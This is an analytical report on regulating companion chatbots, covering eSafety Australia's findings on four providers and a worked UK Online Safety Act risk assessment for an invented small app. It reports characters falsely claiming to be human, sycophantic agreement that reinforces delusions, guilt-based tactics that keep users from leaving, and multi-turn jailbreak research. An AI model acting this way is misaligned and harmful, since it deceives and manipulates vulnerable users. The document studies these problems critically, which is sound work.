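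User reports also work less well for companions than for social media. When someone posts an abusive image on a platform, a stranger can see it and complain. In a private companion chat, the only possible witness is the user, who may have asked for the material or may be a distressed child who doesn't know there is anything to report. Nomi's two confirmed reports about self-harm in three months are therefore almost no evidence of how often its characters discussed it.

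### Checking messages and replies

eSafety asked which models had tools to check users' messages and which had tools to check the replies. The next table shows the share of each company's models that had no such tool. It leaves out models that eSafety considered irrelevant, such as those that only convert text to speech, and one Chai model whose outside host checked messages on Chai's behalf.

| Models with no check | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
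|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, for new child abuse material | 0% | 22% | 44% | 33% |
| Messages, for self-harm | 0% | 22% | 100% | 50% |
| Messages, for pornography | 0% | 22% | 100% | 50% |
| Replies, for new child abuse material | 0% | 11% | 89% | 50% |
| Replies, for self-harm | 0% | 11% | 89% | 17% or 83% |
| Replies, for pornography | 0% | 11% | 89% | 33% or 67% |

These percentages probably describe very few models. eSafety did not publish the totals, but Nomi's figures are all multiples of one sixth and those of Chai and Chub AI are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests about six models at Nomi and nine at each of the other two. If so, the half of Nomi's models that had no check on messages about self-harm amounted to three models. One of them was Nomi's own.

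Nomi has two figures in some rows because eSafety's report is inconsistent. According to the main text, 17% of Nomi's models lacked a check for self-harm in replies, but the description of the accompanying chart gives 83%. It is therefore unclear from the report whether most of Nomi's models had this check or few did. The two pornography figures also look swapped.

Chub AI did not check its models' replies. It told eSafety that it instead chose models it thought less likely to produce adult content, an odd choice for a service that let users switch "not safe for work" material on and off. To detect child abuse material in users' messages, it relied on a list of banned words and phrases, which users can get around by changing the spelling.

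At Chai, the gap was in the checks on the model hosted by an outside partner. The partner checked what users typed, but nobody checked the model's replies. Chai said that checking users' messages was enough to block harmful replies, but an innocent message can still produce one, particularly in a long role play.

eSafety also asked whether the apps could notice a conversation taking a dark turn. It had in mind sentiment analysis, software that judges whether text expresses a positive, negative or neutral feeling. None of the four used it. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and instead used software that tries to identify what the user wants from the conversation. It has a point, since a sad scene in a story can look much like a sad user. Nomi argued that a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress and respond with empathy without needing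 a separate tool. This may often be true of good models, but the report includes no evidence from Nomi of how often its own model got it right.

### What happened after a warning sign

Character.AI directed users to support when a message matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm. eSafety concluded that Chai and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message, and that Chub AI neither checked messages for self-harm nor directed users to help.

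This finding is less certain for Chai than it appears. Elsewhere in the report, eSafety quotes Chai as saying the separate model that answered flagged messages provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Chai may have introduced this after September 2025, since eSafety's list of later improvements includes redirecting messages linked to certain harms. Alternatively, eSafety may not have counted a chatbot's reply as a referral.

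A helpline number is one of the cheapest safety features an app can have. A seven-person company might struggle to hire moderators, but lack of money cannot explain why Nomi had not included a helpline number.

Responses to child abuse material varied even more. Providers can identify known images by comparing them with a database of digital fingerprints, but a classifier or a person has to recognise new material. When users uploaded known images, Character.AI reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that receives such reports. It did not report new material that it detected in users' messages. It banned or suspended users when it detected new material in a model's reply, but not when it detected such material only in the user's request.

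Nomi suspended a user for seven days after the user repeatedly tried to generate child abuse material. eSafety did not consider the suspension an appropriate response to unlawful behaviour. Chub AI described a much firmer response. It said that when it detected such images in a user's prompt, it removed them, reported them to an enforcement authority, warned the user that the behaviour was criminal and deleted the account.

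Neither Chai nor Nomi stated that it reported child abuse material to anyone. eSafety went further in its press release about the report, saying that the two companies did not report it. Their silence is weaker evidence of this than an admission would be, although a company that had made such reports would have had good reason to mention them. Australia's standards require companion providers to report both known and new material, and American law requires US-based providers to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC.

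Lack of resources does not explain this pattern well. Chub AI described reporting to the authorities despite having no safety staff, while Chai, with 6.5 safety staff, did not. Size seems to matter more for expensive work, such as running classifiers on every model, which only Character.AI did.

### Testing and error rates

All four companies did some red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Character.AI and Chai said they tested every model in use, while Nomi and Chub AI tested only some. eSafety calls testing every model best practice but accepts that a provider may lack the skills, money or staff to do it.

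What a company does with its test results matters at least as much as the testing itself. Nomi said it had held back models that failed its self-harm tests and had used thousands of volunteer testers. Chai and Character.AI retrained their classifiers. Chub AI changed nothing in response to its tests during the three months. None of the four used the formal AI safety frameworks on eSafety's list, though Character.AI said its work followed their underlying principles.

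eSafety also asked how often each safety tool made mistakes. Chub AI did not have the figures. Nomi had once had them for some of its tools but had stopped recording them more than a year earlier. Chai rated its tools as having high, medium or low error rates. Character.AI said that its methods did not produce a single error rate, but that it measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the tool flags. Recall is what a worried parent would want to know, but eSafety's report gives no figure for it.

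Without error rates, the percentages in the second table show only where a company had installed a tool. A provider whose filter missed half of all suicidal messages could still report a filter on every model. eSafety says that its report does not comment on how effective the tools were, and that it ran no technical tests to verify what the companies told it.

This makes some answers much more reliable than others. A company has little reason to claim falsely that it has no safety staff or checks none of its chatbot's replies, so those admissions are probably accurate. Character.AI's assurance that it checked everything deserves more caution, because the company had an interest in sounding thorough and no one tested the claim. The law required the company to answer truthfully, but it could truthfully say it checked everything even if its filter was ineffective.

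Among the better-supported findings is that none of the four providers had robust age checks. They relied on app-store ratings or on users stating their own age. Chai took no action even when it found users below its minimum age, while the other three said they permanently banned or suspended such users.

### What the companies changed

All four companies made changes around this time, though not always because of the notice. Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026 and ended open-ended chat for under-18s there. It also told eSafety it was developing a tool to detect negative emotional cues and intervene in a crisis. Of the four companies' changes, these responded most directly to the risk to children, but Character.AI was also under pressure from lawsuits.

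Chai said that from 8 March 2026 it no longer offered free access in Australia. People could still download the app but had to pay for a subscription before they could chat. A subscription may deter a child who has no bank card, but it does not establish anyone's age. The new codes on age-restricted material took effect the next day, which suggests that the notice was not the main reason for the change. Chai also improved its system for user reports.

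Nomi improved its detection of child sexual abuse and self-harm material, partly through the hidden instruction it added to every character. It also committed to "implementing further age assurance functionality", but there is no published detail on what that would involve. An instruction is cheap and quick to add, which suits a small company, but it fails if the model doesn't follow it. A separate filter can still block a bad reply when that happens.

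Chub AI said that from July 2025 it had blocked all explicit companions for Australian users. People who searched for some of them saw the message "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN". A VPN, or virtual private network, can make a user appear to be in another country, so the company was telling people how to get around its own restriction. On 1 October 2025 it geo-blocked Australia entirely.

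The dates in eSafety's report show that Chub AI withdrew from Australia 15 days before eSafety sent the notices, so the press release is wrong to list the withdrawal among the changes made since companies received them. Earlier contact may have played a part, because the main report says Chub AI decided to leave when eSafety was engaging with providers about the Expectations. Chub AI still answered the notice after closing its service to Australians.

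eSafety called the four companies' moves positive developments. Apart from Chub AI's withdrawal, the published evidence for them consists largely of what the companies said. The Act would have allowed the regulator to demand repeat reports at intervals of between six and 24 months, but it chose a one-off notice, so the companies did not have to come back with figures showing whether their changes had worked.

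### After March 2026

With the new codes in force, eSafety can order a provider to comply as well as question it. eSafety (2026) announced its first such order in May, against an Argentina-based "nudify" service, which makes sexually explicit fake images from photographs of real people. The service was attracting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month and had not replied when eSafety contacted it. The order gave it 14 days to stop children getting access or risk a court penalty.

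In June, eSafety's *Direction to comply* (2026) cited another case of inadequate age checks on a service that could generate pornography, without naming the provider. By early December 2026, the regulator did not appear to have announced enforcement action against any named companion provider, including the three from the report that still operated in Australia. It may have been negotiating in private, or may have been satisfied with the three providers' changes. It had also said it would act first against high-risk services that refused to cooperate, and these three had at least answered its questions.

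Parliament later passed legislation creating a "digital duty of care", on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The lower house had amended the bill to require services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports. The amendment does not ban children from using chatbots.

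## Risk assessment by a provider with a handful of staff

eSafety's notices asked four companies what they had already done about safety. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a provider has to start earlier, by working out how its service could cause harm and writing down its conclusions. This duty applies to every user-to-user and search service, whatever its size.

Tansy is an invented companion app with seven staff, none of whom works only on safety. It licenses its language model from a large American developer and uses a second licensed model to make pictures of its characters. Users can publish the characters they create in a library, where other people can find them through search or recommendations. Users cannot message or follow each other or leave comments. Tansy has 250,000 monthly users in the UK, bans explicit images and asks new users to tick a box saying that they are 18.

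The library makes Tansy a user-to-user service. This example follows Ofcom's view that the duties extend to private conversations with user-made characters. If Rei-Anderson's narrower reading is correct, Tansy mainly has to assess what users publish in the library, which is a much smaller job.

### Are children likely to use it?

Tansy begins with the children's access assessment. In the first stage, it decides whether children can access the service. A provider can answer no only if it has highly effective age assurance. Wiggin explains that such a provider records the result and its evidence and does not need to go further. Tansy's tick box does not count as highly effective age assurance.

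The second stage is met if a significant number of children use the service or if it is of a kind likely to attract them. The *Online Safety Act 2023* gives no figure for "significant", but its definition includes a number that is significant as a proportion of the service's UK users.

Tansy doesn't know how many of its users are children, because it knows only the ages they claimed when they signed up. But other evidence, such as cartoon-style characters, complaints from parents and conversations about homework, should lead it to conclude that children are likely to use the app. Ofcom's *Quick guide to children's access assessments* explains that a provider that reaches this conclusion must carry out a children's risk assessment and put protections for children in place.

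### Assessing illegal content

The main duty is in section 9 of the Act, in the part headed *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*. Tansy must assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal content and how likely people are to use the app to commit crimes. It must also consider how severe the harm could be and how its features, business model and safety systems affect the risk.

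The assessment must be "suitable and sufficient". According to Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026), this means that it covers everything listed in the Act, is specific to the service and reflects the risks accurately enough for the provider to choose appropriate safety measures. Tansy could not copy another company's assessment and change the name. Its assessment might also fall short of the standard if Tansy ignored its users' complaints.

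Ofcom sorts more than 130 priority offences into 18 kinds of illegal content, including terrorism, fraud, animal cruelty and cyberflashing. Tansy first answers yes-or-no questions about its features. Each "yes" identifies a risk factor that Ofcom associates with particular crimes. Tansy must then grade its risk for each kind of content as high, medium, low or negligible, and give one further grade for any other illegal content.

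Tansy would answer yes to six questions. Children use the app, creators have public profiles, and they can publish under pseudonyms. Users can also post images (character portraits) and search for other users' characters, and an algorithm recommends characters to them. Every provider must also consider its user base, business model and commercial profile. Tansy's size counts against it in the commercial profile, because Ofcom warns that companies with few staff or little money may be worse at managing risk.

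Tansy next grades the risks using evidence. For suicide and self-harm, it has a handful of complaints and a filter whose error rate it has never measured. Its audience of 250,000 is well below the 700,000 at which Ofcom's guidance begins to treat audience size as a sign of medium risk. But Ofcom also says that severe harm can justify a high grade even if it affects few people, and that a provider with inconclusive evidence should choose the higher grade. Tansy should enter at least "medium", and "high" if tests show that its characters readily encourage suicide.

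Ofcom's guidance on child sexual abuse images fits Tansy better because it expressly covers services on which users can generate images. Tansy therefore cannot grade its risk as "negligible". It could qualify for "low" if it had few of the listed risk factors and no evidence of such images, but a lack of evidence is weak support for that grade if nobody has checked. Tansy should grade its risk as "medium" until it has a reliable way to check every picture.

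Most of the other grades need less work, although Tansy must still explain them. It would probably grade the proceeds of crime as "low" because nobody has complained about money laundering and users cannot contact one another.

### What counts as evidence

Ofcom expects every provider to use "core" evidence, which includes complaints, data about users, past incidents and information about how well existing safety measures work. Large services (those with more than 7 million UK users) should generally add "enhanced" evidence, such as product tests, outside experts' views or independent audits. The same applies to smaller services that have several risk factors for a particular harm or whose core evidence leaves them unsure.

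Tansy falls into the last group. Its core evidence is limited because user reports reveal little about private conversations. It needs to test the model even though it is far too small to count as a large service.

To assess the risk of self-harm, two employees could write a few hundred messages from imaginary users in varying degrees of distress, run them through several popular characters and count the dangerous replies. They cannot test the image generator this way, since making a sexual image of a child is generally a crime, even to test a product. They could instead disconnect the generator and check whether the filter blocks requests for such images. Tansy should also ask its suppliers for their own test results, but those results will not show what happens once a user has written a character's personality.

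### The children's assessment and the written record

The second assessment covers material harmful to children, including some legal material. According to Ofcom's *Children's Risk Assessment Guidance and Children's Risk Profiles*, a provider must consider age groups separately, along with the effects of the service's design and how children use it. Tansy would have to ask, for example, whether a character might praise a 13-year-old for skipping meals. Tansy can reuse its self-harm tests, but Ofcom requires a separate record for each assessment.

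Tansy will find the age groups difficult because almost all its users claim to be adults. It could look for signs of age in a sample of chats, but that would mean reading intimate conversations, and Ofcom reminds providers that data protection law still applies. A small company might reasonably use published research on children instead and explain why it did so.

Each record must give the date, the evidence and the reasons for every grade. It must also list the safety measures the provider has taken or plans to take, and explain how the provider will keep the assessment up to date. Finally, it must name the people who completed and approved the assessment and the person responsible for it, though at Tansy the founder might fill all three roles.

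Many far larger companies did not meet these requirements in the first year. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) covers 104 records that the regulator requested and received. *New Year New Risk Assessment*, a summary by the law firm Katten, reports that 69 of them did not name a responsible person. Ofcom asked 11 providers to revisit their records and five to reconsider their risk levels. It also found surprisingly little information about whether safety measures worked. Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) adds that one major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed. The foundation campaigns for stricter regulation, but its example comes from Ofcom's findings.

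### How long it would take

The table sets out the work for Tansy's first year. The staff days are rough estimates for this invented company, not Ofcom's figures. They assume that Tansy can search its chat logs and does not hire a lawyer.

| Task | What Tansy enters | Main evidence | Estimated staff days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's access assessment | Children can use the app and are likely to | Sign-up process, artwork, complaints | 0.5–1 |
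| Risk factors | Six specific factors, three general ones and the two AI models | List of features, Ofcom's guidance, suppliers' documents | 2–3 |
| Review of existing evidence | Past incidents and how the company handled them | Complaints, filter logs, a sample of chats | 3–4 |
| Testing | How often the characters and filters fail | Test conversations and blocked image requests | 5–8 |
| Illegal content grades | 18 grades, plus one for other illegal content | All of the above | 4–5 |
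| Children's risk assessment | Grades for harmful content, with separate consideration of age groups | The same tests, plus research on children | 4–5 |
| Measures and approval | Safety measures, a named person and a review date | Ofcom's codes of practice | 1–2 |

The total is about 20 to 28 days, or less than 2% of the working time of seven full-time staff. Tansy can spare that time, although the work would probably fall on one or two people who also have to keep the app running. Testing takes the most time and is also the step a hurried company could most easily skip. Ofcom provides free online help, including the *Children's access assessment tool* and *Your online safety risk assessment*, which takes providers through the process in steps.

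### The risk factors leave out the model

Tansy could answer all of Ofcom's questions about its features without mentioning that it runs a language model. The questions cover features that let users communicate with one another, such as livestreaming, group messages and comments. On a companion app, the danger comes mainly from what the model writes.

This can produce odd results. Ofcom lists 13 risk factors for suicide and self-harm, of which Tansy has three: pseudonymous users, posted images and recommendations. It lists six for the proceeds of crime, and Tansy also has three of those: public profiles, the potential for fake profiles, and a search function. Ofcom says that a service with a large proportion of the factors for a harm may be at higher risk of it. By that measure alone, Tansy would seem to be at higher risk for the proceeds of crime than for suicide and self-harm.

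Ofcom warns providers not to apply its tables mechanically and tells them to look for characteristics of their service that its list omits. A careful provider would therefore add the model itself, because a provider that only completes the questionnaire could miss its most important risk.

Ofcom's *Illegal Harms updates* (2026) records that the End Violence Against Women Coalition and the Molly Rose Foundation asked it to add generative AI to the risk factors before it revised the guidance in June. Ofcom added research on chatbots to its background evidence about suicide and self-harm, but declined to make generative AI a risk factor "at this stage". It said doing so properly would mean reviewing many kinds of crime, which would have delayed the changes needed for two newly prioritised offences.

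Ofcom also rejected a proposal to add repeated engagement as a risk factor, saying that providers with direct or group messaging already have to consider the effect of repeated contact. That covers platforms where one person can keep messaging another, but Tansy's users exchange messages only with characters, so it has neither feature. Nothing in the questionnaire would prompt Tansy to consider what a character might do over several months.

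### When the supplier changes the model

A provider must assess the effects of a "significant change" to its service before making it. Tansy would clearly have to do this before adding group chats. Its duty is less clear if its supplier updates the language model overnight and the characters begin to answer differently.

Ofcom's examples of significant changes include adding a new machine-learning model to a recommender system. They don't mention updating the model that writes a chatbot's replies, but a major update still seems to meet Ofcom's general criteria, which include changes that materially affect a substantial proportion of users, a vulnerable group such as children, or the effectiveness of safety measures. A new model could affect all three, for example if it is worse at following Tansy's instruction not to discuss methods of suicide. Ofcom says a change generally has to be larger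 to trigger a new assessment at a small service than at a big one, but replacing the model behind every conversation is a large change for a service of any size.

The wording of the duty causes more difficulty, because Tansy must act before "making" a change, but here the supplier made it, perhaps without telling anyone. Tansy could argue that it could not have assessed a change it did not know about. Ofcom could reply that Tansy made a decision about the design of its service when it connected its app to a model that updates automatically. Even if Tansy won that argument, it would still have to review its existing assessment once it noticed the change, because it must keep that assessment up to date.

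Ofcom's case against X may clarify part of this. Mondaq's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* reports that the regulator is examining whether X failed to assess the risk of illegal content before introducing or modifying Grok. Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom Online Safety Bulletin December 2025* (2025) reproduces a bulletin in which Ofcom said it would monitor whether providers assess risks before adding AI functions. The investigation and the bulletin both suggest that Ofcom regards at least some changes to AI as significant. However, X's position is easier to judge than Tansy's because X and the company that supplies Grok have the same owner, while Tansy has little influence over its supplier.

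Tansy can avoid much of the problem by using a fixed version of the model, if its supplier offers one, and repeating its tests before moving to the next. Retesting with a saved set of conversations might take one or two days per update. Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so Tansy should also ask for a contract that requires notice of withdrawal. It would need to take similar care when changing its own system prompt, since one new sentence there can alter every character.

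Ofcom also lists a change in the number of employees as a possible significant change if it affects a provider's ability to manage risk. If the only engineer who understood Tansy's filters resigned, the company might need a new assessment and have nobody to write it.

### Testing conversations that last for weeks

Tansy's few hundred test messages would show how a character responds to a sudden mention of suicide. They would show much less about how it would respond to a user who has talked to it every night for a month, because by then the app sends the model a long history of jokes, confessions and role play with each new message.

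A good score on single-message tests may prove little about a chatbot's safety over a longer conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had people try to get harmful answers out of protected models over several messages. The testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had let through fewer than 10% of automated single-message attacks. Their 537 successful conversations contain 2,912 prompts, or about five each, and conversations with a companion chatbot can be much longer. However, the testers were trying to break the model, which a lonely user usually isn't.

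*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of ordinary task. The models received the instructions either all at once or one piece at a time from a simulated user. Performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces, mostly because the models became less reliable. The study did not measure safety, and newer models may do better, but it gives another reason not to assume that a model will behave the same way late in a conversation as it does at the start.

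Neither study is nearly as long as a companion relationship. Tansy could simulate longer ones by using a second language model to play the user. Thirty simulated users who each sent 40 messages a day for three weeks would produce 25,200 exchanges. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a person 70 hours, so Tansy would have to use a classifier to flag the worst and check a sample by hand. Seven people could manage this, especially if they tested only the most popular characters. But a simulated user cannot become attached to a character, so this method is better at finding dangerous replies than at measuring how the relationship affects someone.

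Real conversations would be better evidence. Tansy could compare how often its filter flags replies in a user's first and tenth weeks without anyone reading most of the chats. Ofcom's guidance recommends product testing and analysis of past incidents, but its example of testing is about recommender systems. Ofcom could help small providers by describing an adequate test of a long conversation, which they now have to work out for themselves.

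### The Australian alternative

Australia's standard for designated internet services uses risk assessment mainly to sort services into three tiers, which determine their obligations. A provider must consider the risk that its service will generate prohibited material, as well as the risk that users will share it. This requirement suits Tansy better than the British questions about how users communicate.

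The list of harms is also shorter. The Australian standard and codes concentrate on categories such as child sexual exploitation, terrorism, pornography and self-harm, so Tansy would not need to grade its risk of assisting unlawful immigration. But a tier is a crude summary. Tansy would learn more from a full British assessment, done well, about which features cause which problems and whether its safety measures work.

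### How much should a small company have to do?

Supporters of lighter duties can point to services that pose little danger. Ofcom gives the example of a small game with 15,000 monthly UK users, a chat function and no history of fraud, which it would grade as low-risk for fraud. The game's owner still has to consider the other 17 kinds of illegal content. Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act* notes that some services shut down rather than try to comply. The Middle Tech Coalition, an industry group, suggested merging more of the overlapping categories to make the process more efficient in its response to Ofcom's March 2026 consultation on its guidance.

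Ofcom merged suicide and self-harm into one category, and the effect on small services shows why others worry about lighter duties. Some measures in its codes apply only to services that are large or have a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of harm. These include staff training, performance targets for moderation and a system for tracking new harms. The Samaritans and the Online Safety Act Network, a civil society group, pointed out that a small service whose only serious risks are suicide and self-harm would now count as having one risk and avoid these measures.

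Ofcom replied that few services fit this description, and that separating the categories would bring marginal benefits while making compliance more expensive for everyone else. It also said it could still take enforcement action against a service with only one serious risk. This may be reasonable for the platforms Ofcom regulates now, but a companion app could easily be one of the exceptions. Tansy has two medium grades because of its image generator. If it removed the generator, suicide and self-harm might be its only serious risk, and the extra measures would no longer apply even though its conversations had not changed.

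The system also gives providers a reason to understate their risk, since a higher risk grade can bring more work. Ofcom reads only a small share of the assessments. *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (Ofcom, 2026) reports that in April the regulator demanded more than 70 from over 40 of the "largest and riskiest" services. Katten cites an estimate of 100,000 services in scope. Tansy could file a poor assessment and hear nothing from Ofcom for years.

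Scrutiny from a regulator, when it comes, can improve how a provider handles risk. Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services* describes how the provider of Pixeldrain, a file-sharing service, reassessed its risks after Ofcom contacted it and began checking uploads against known child abuse images. Ofcom's "Small But Risky Taskforce", which deals with services that pose high risks for their size, could prompt similar changes at companion apps that fall under the Act.

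Exempting Tansy because it has seven employees would make little sense, since 20 to 28 days is a modest demand on a company whose characters talk privately with a quarter of a million people. It would be more sensible to require less paperwork for crimes that its service could hardly facilitate, which would leave staff more time to test what the characters say to a user in distress, including one who has talked with them for months.

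## What content duties catch and miss in a private conversation

After assessing its risks, a provider such as Tansy, the invented seven-person company, must reduce them. The Online Safety Act defines most of this work in terms of content. It lists kinds of harmful material that the provider must prevent users from encountering, or find and remove. This approach suits some of the harms a companion chatbot can cause much better than others.

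### Whose crime is a chatbot's message?

According to OSA Network's *Annex D Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, content on its own is not an offence, but certain behaviour linked to it can be. So a provider deciding whether a message is illegal content under section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* has to look for a person behind it, usually one with a particular state of mind.

The test in section 192 of the Act is whether the provider has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of the offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. The provider does not need proof to the standard of a criminal court.

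A chatbot has no state of mind to infer. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) says, "Bots are not alive, so cannot commit offences." Section 192 partly settles whose intent counts instead. The provider must consider the intent of the person who controls the bot or, if it doesn't know who that is, of a person "who may be assumed to control" it.

This works well for the bots that Ofcom describes, which carry out a predefined task such as posting spam, because whoever set up the bot chose the message. Nobody chooses what a companion chatbot says in that way. Suppose a Tansy user publishes a character, a gloomy Victorian poet, and the poet tells a suicidal user to go ahead. The offence is to do something capable of encouraging another person's suicide, with the intent to encourage it. The poet's creator only wanted a gloomy character and never saw the conversation. Neither Tansy,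 which runs the app, nor the developer that licensed it the model intended to encourage suicide. The suicidal user steered the conversation, but the offence concerns the suicide of another person. If the law requires a real person to have had the intent, the poet's message might not be illegal content.

A more workable reading would let the provider infer intent. When somebody makes a credible threat of suicide, Ofcom considers it reasonable to assume that any comment explicitly encouraging it was made with intent. If section 192 lets a provider imagine that a person produced the poet's words, the provider can make the same inference about them. The phrase "may be assumed" gives this reading some support, and it would be odd for Parliament to provide that a bot's output can amount to an offence and then make that impossible for the bots people talk to most. But this reading means attributing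 to someone a decision that nobody made. Winston Taylor finds an inference of intent more convincing for a chatbot that follows fixed rules than for an AI model whose replies are less predictable.

Intent causes less trouble with images. For extreme pornography, Ofcom tells providers to assume that whoever posted the image had the necessary state of mind. The problem also doesn't arise under the rules on content harmful to children, since Winston Taylor notes that these depend on the content's effect on children, not on who or what created it.

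Australian law also uses intent in places. UTS (2025) describes a dispute over a post on X about a transgender man, which depended on the definition of cyber-abuse of an adult. Material meets that definition only if an ordinary reasonable person would think the poster probably intended serious harm. The tribunal's deputy president wrote that without this element the law would become "a broadly available censorship tool based on emotional responses". Intent rules protect people who speak clumsily or in anger. A chatbot doesn't need that protection, but the person talking to it may want the freedom to read what it writes.

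Tansy can avoid most of this problem. Ofcom does not require a provider to judge whether content is illegal if the provider's own terms ban a wider range of content and it applies them properly. Tansy could prohibit any reply that encourages suicide, regardless of intent, which would cost much less than legal advice on a fictional character's mental state. But this only helps if the provider is willing. To act against a provider that let such replies through, Ofcom would still have to argue that they were illegal.

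### Moderating a conversation with one reader

The Act requires user-to-user services to have systems to "swiftly take down" illegal content once they know about it. The table compares how this and other common safety measures work on a social platform and in a private companion chat.

| Measure | On a social platform | In a private companion chat |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Anyone who sees a post can complain | Only the user can complain, and may not want to |
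| Hash matching (comparing files with fingerprints of known images) | Finds copies of known abuse images | Finds known images that a user uploads, but not new ones that the app generates |
| Takedown | Stops more people from seeing a post | Comes too late for the only reader |
| Filtering | Often acts after publication | Can block a reply before the user sees it |
| Refusal | Has no equivalent, because people write the posts | Lets the model decline a dangerous request, though it may fail in a long role play |
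| Crisis referral | Offers help next to a post or search result | Can offer help within the conversation |
| Changing the model | Has no close equivalent | Can alter every character at once |

Takedown does have a use on a companion app. The app feeds old messages back to the model, so deleting a harmful exchange from the saved history stops it from shaping later replies. Deleting it from the training data also keeps it out of the next version of the model.

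The more useful measures act before or during the conversation. Winston Taylor suggests borrowing methods from livestreaming, where moderators must also handle content as it appears.

A filter that blocks too much can also cause harm. Ofcom warns that removing lawful posts about suicide may make the person who wrote them feel more isolated and add to the stigma around mental illness. The guidance concerns people's posts, but a user who confides in a warm, attentive character and gets a stock refusal could feel much the same. A better response would withhold information about suicide methods, offer a helpline and continue the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier work which found that a small percentage of companion users disclose mental health crises, and that chatbots often reply inadequately or even harmfully.

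Fiction makes filtering harder. Ofcom says fictional descriptions of suicide are unlikely to involve criminal intent unless the fiction seems to disguise the real meaning. On a companion app, almost everything happens inside some kind of story. If a user types "goodnight forever" during a role play about a doomed knight, the words could be the knight's dialogue or the user's own farewell, and the filter may misclassify them.

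Earlier messages would help it guess. For suicide content, Ofcom expects a provider to read enough preceding messages to understand the context but no more, to protect privacy. A few posts usually give enough context on a forum, but the relevant message in a companion chat may be three weeks old. Under Section 192, the information a provider can reasonably get depends partly on its size and capacity. But Ofcom thinks the smallest services can generally get the same relevant information as larger ones, so Tansy could not easily use its size as an excuse.

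Whether providers must search for illegal content is also disputed. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft law, argued in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry that the Act obliges platforms to do so without waiting for complaints, and said that Ofcom had denied this in its own evidence (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The answer matters more for companion providers than for social networks, because companion providers learn so little from complaints.

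### Harm without a harmful message

Under Ofcom's guidance, a "course of conduct" spread over many messages can amount to the crime of encouraging suicide or serious self-harm. Serious self-harm includes psychiatric harm, and can include starving oneself to the point of severe injury. A character that spent weeks urging a teenager to stop eating would therefore come closer to producing illegal content than one that praised a single skipped meal. But the harm encouraged has to be really serious, and the same difficulty over intent applies.

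Other harms don't clearly fit on the Act's lists. Phillips asked characters on Character.AI whether they were human. One replied "Yes, I am. Why do you ask?" Another, playing Oscar Wilde, claimed to be "quite human" and wished for better champagne. The nearest offence is knowingly sending false information with the intent to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm, and neither reply fits that description. The Wilde character probably fooled nobody. The same answer would be much more troubling from a realistic girlfriend character to someone who sincerely wanted to know, but the law on illegal content treats both cases the same.

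Reinforced delusion is even harder to define as a type of content. A user might say that the neighbours can read his thoughts, and the character might reply, "I believe you." That reply is lawful, and in many other conversations it would be kind. De Freitas and colleagues connect the broader problem to sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or mirror their beliefs. Developers train models partly on what people prefer, and people often prefer agreement.

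A companion can also hurt its user by disappearing or changing. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported reactions resembling grief, according to research that De Freitas and colleagues cite. Content rules do not address this harm, because it comes from removing content. They may cause it if a provider complies by deleting a popular character or installing a safer model that makes every character sound unfamiliar. Small providers are especially likely to cause this harm because they can run out of money and close. Giving users a few weeks' notice and a chance to save old conversations would cost little and might reduce the harm.

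### Keeping users from leaving

The best evidence on manipulative design concerns the moment when a user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The rate passed 50% in the longest conversations, so any tactic that relies on a goodbye will mostly reach the most engaged users.

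The researchers then tested six widely used apps: PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. In each of 1,200 conversations, the language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye. In 37% of the replies to these farewells, the character used one of six manipulative tactics, including making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint. Typical examples were "You're leaving already?" and an offer to show the user a selfie.

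In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies to a goodbye increased users' activity afterward by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect. People normally write very little after a goodbye, so even a 14-fold increase could be only a few messages. The study does not establish that companies made chatbots reply this way on purpose, since a model trained on human dialogue might learn to be clingy without anyone asking for it. Four exchanges with a simulated user are also very different from a relationship of several months.

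Companies have some commercial reason to stop using these tactics. In the final experiment, the tactics made people feel manipulated and left them more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others. However, a business that earns money from advertisements or subscriptions may notice the extra time people spend on the app well before it notices the lost customers.

The sentence "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is ordinary and doesn't breach any rule about illegal content. It becomes a problem because of when a companion character says it and how often.

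### Loneliness and dependence

The evidence that companions make people lonelier is weaker. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults, with an average age of 34, either to chat with Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days or to play word games for the same time. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

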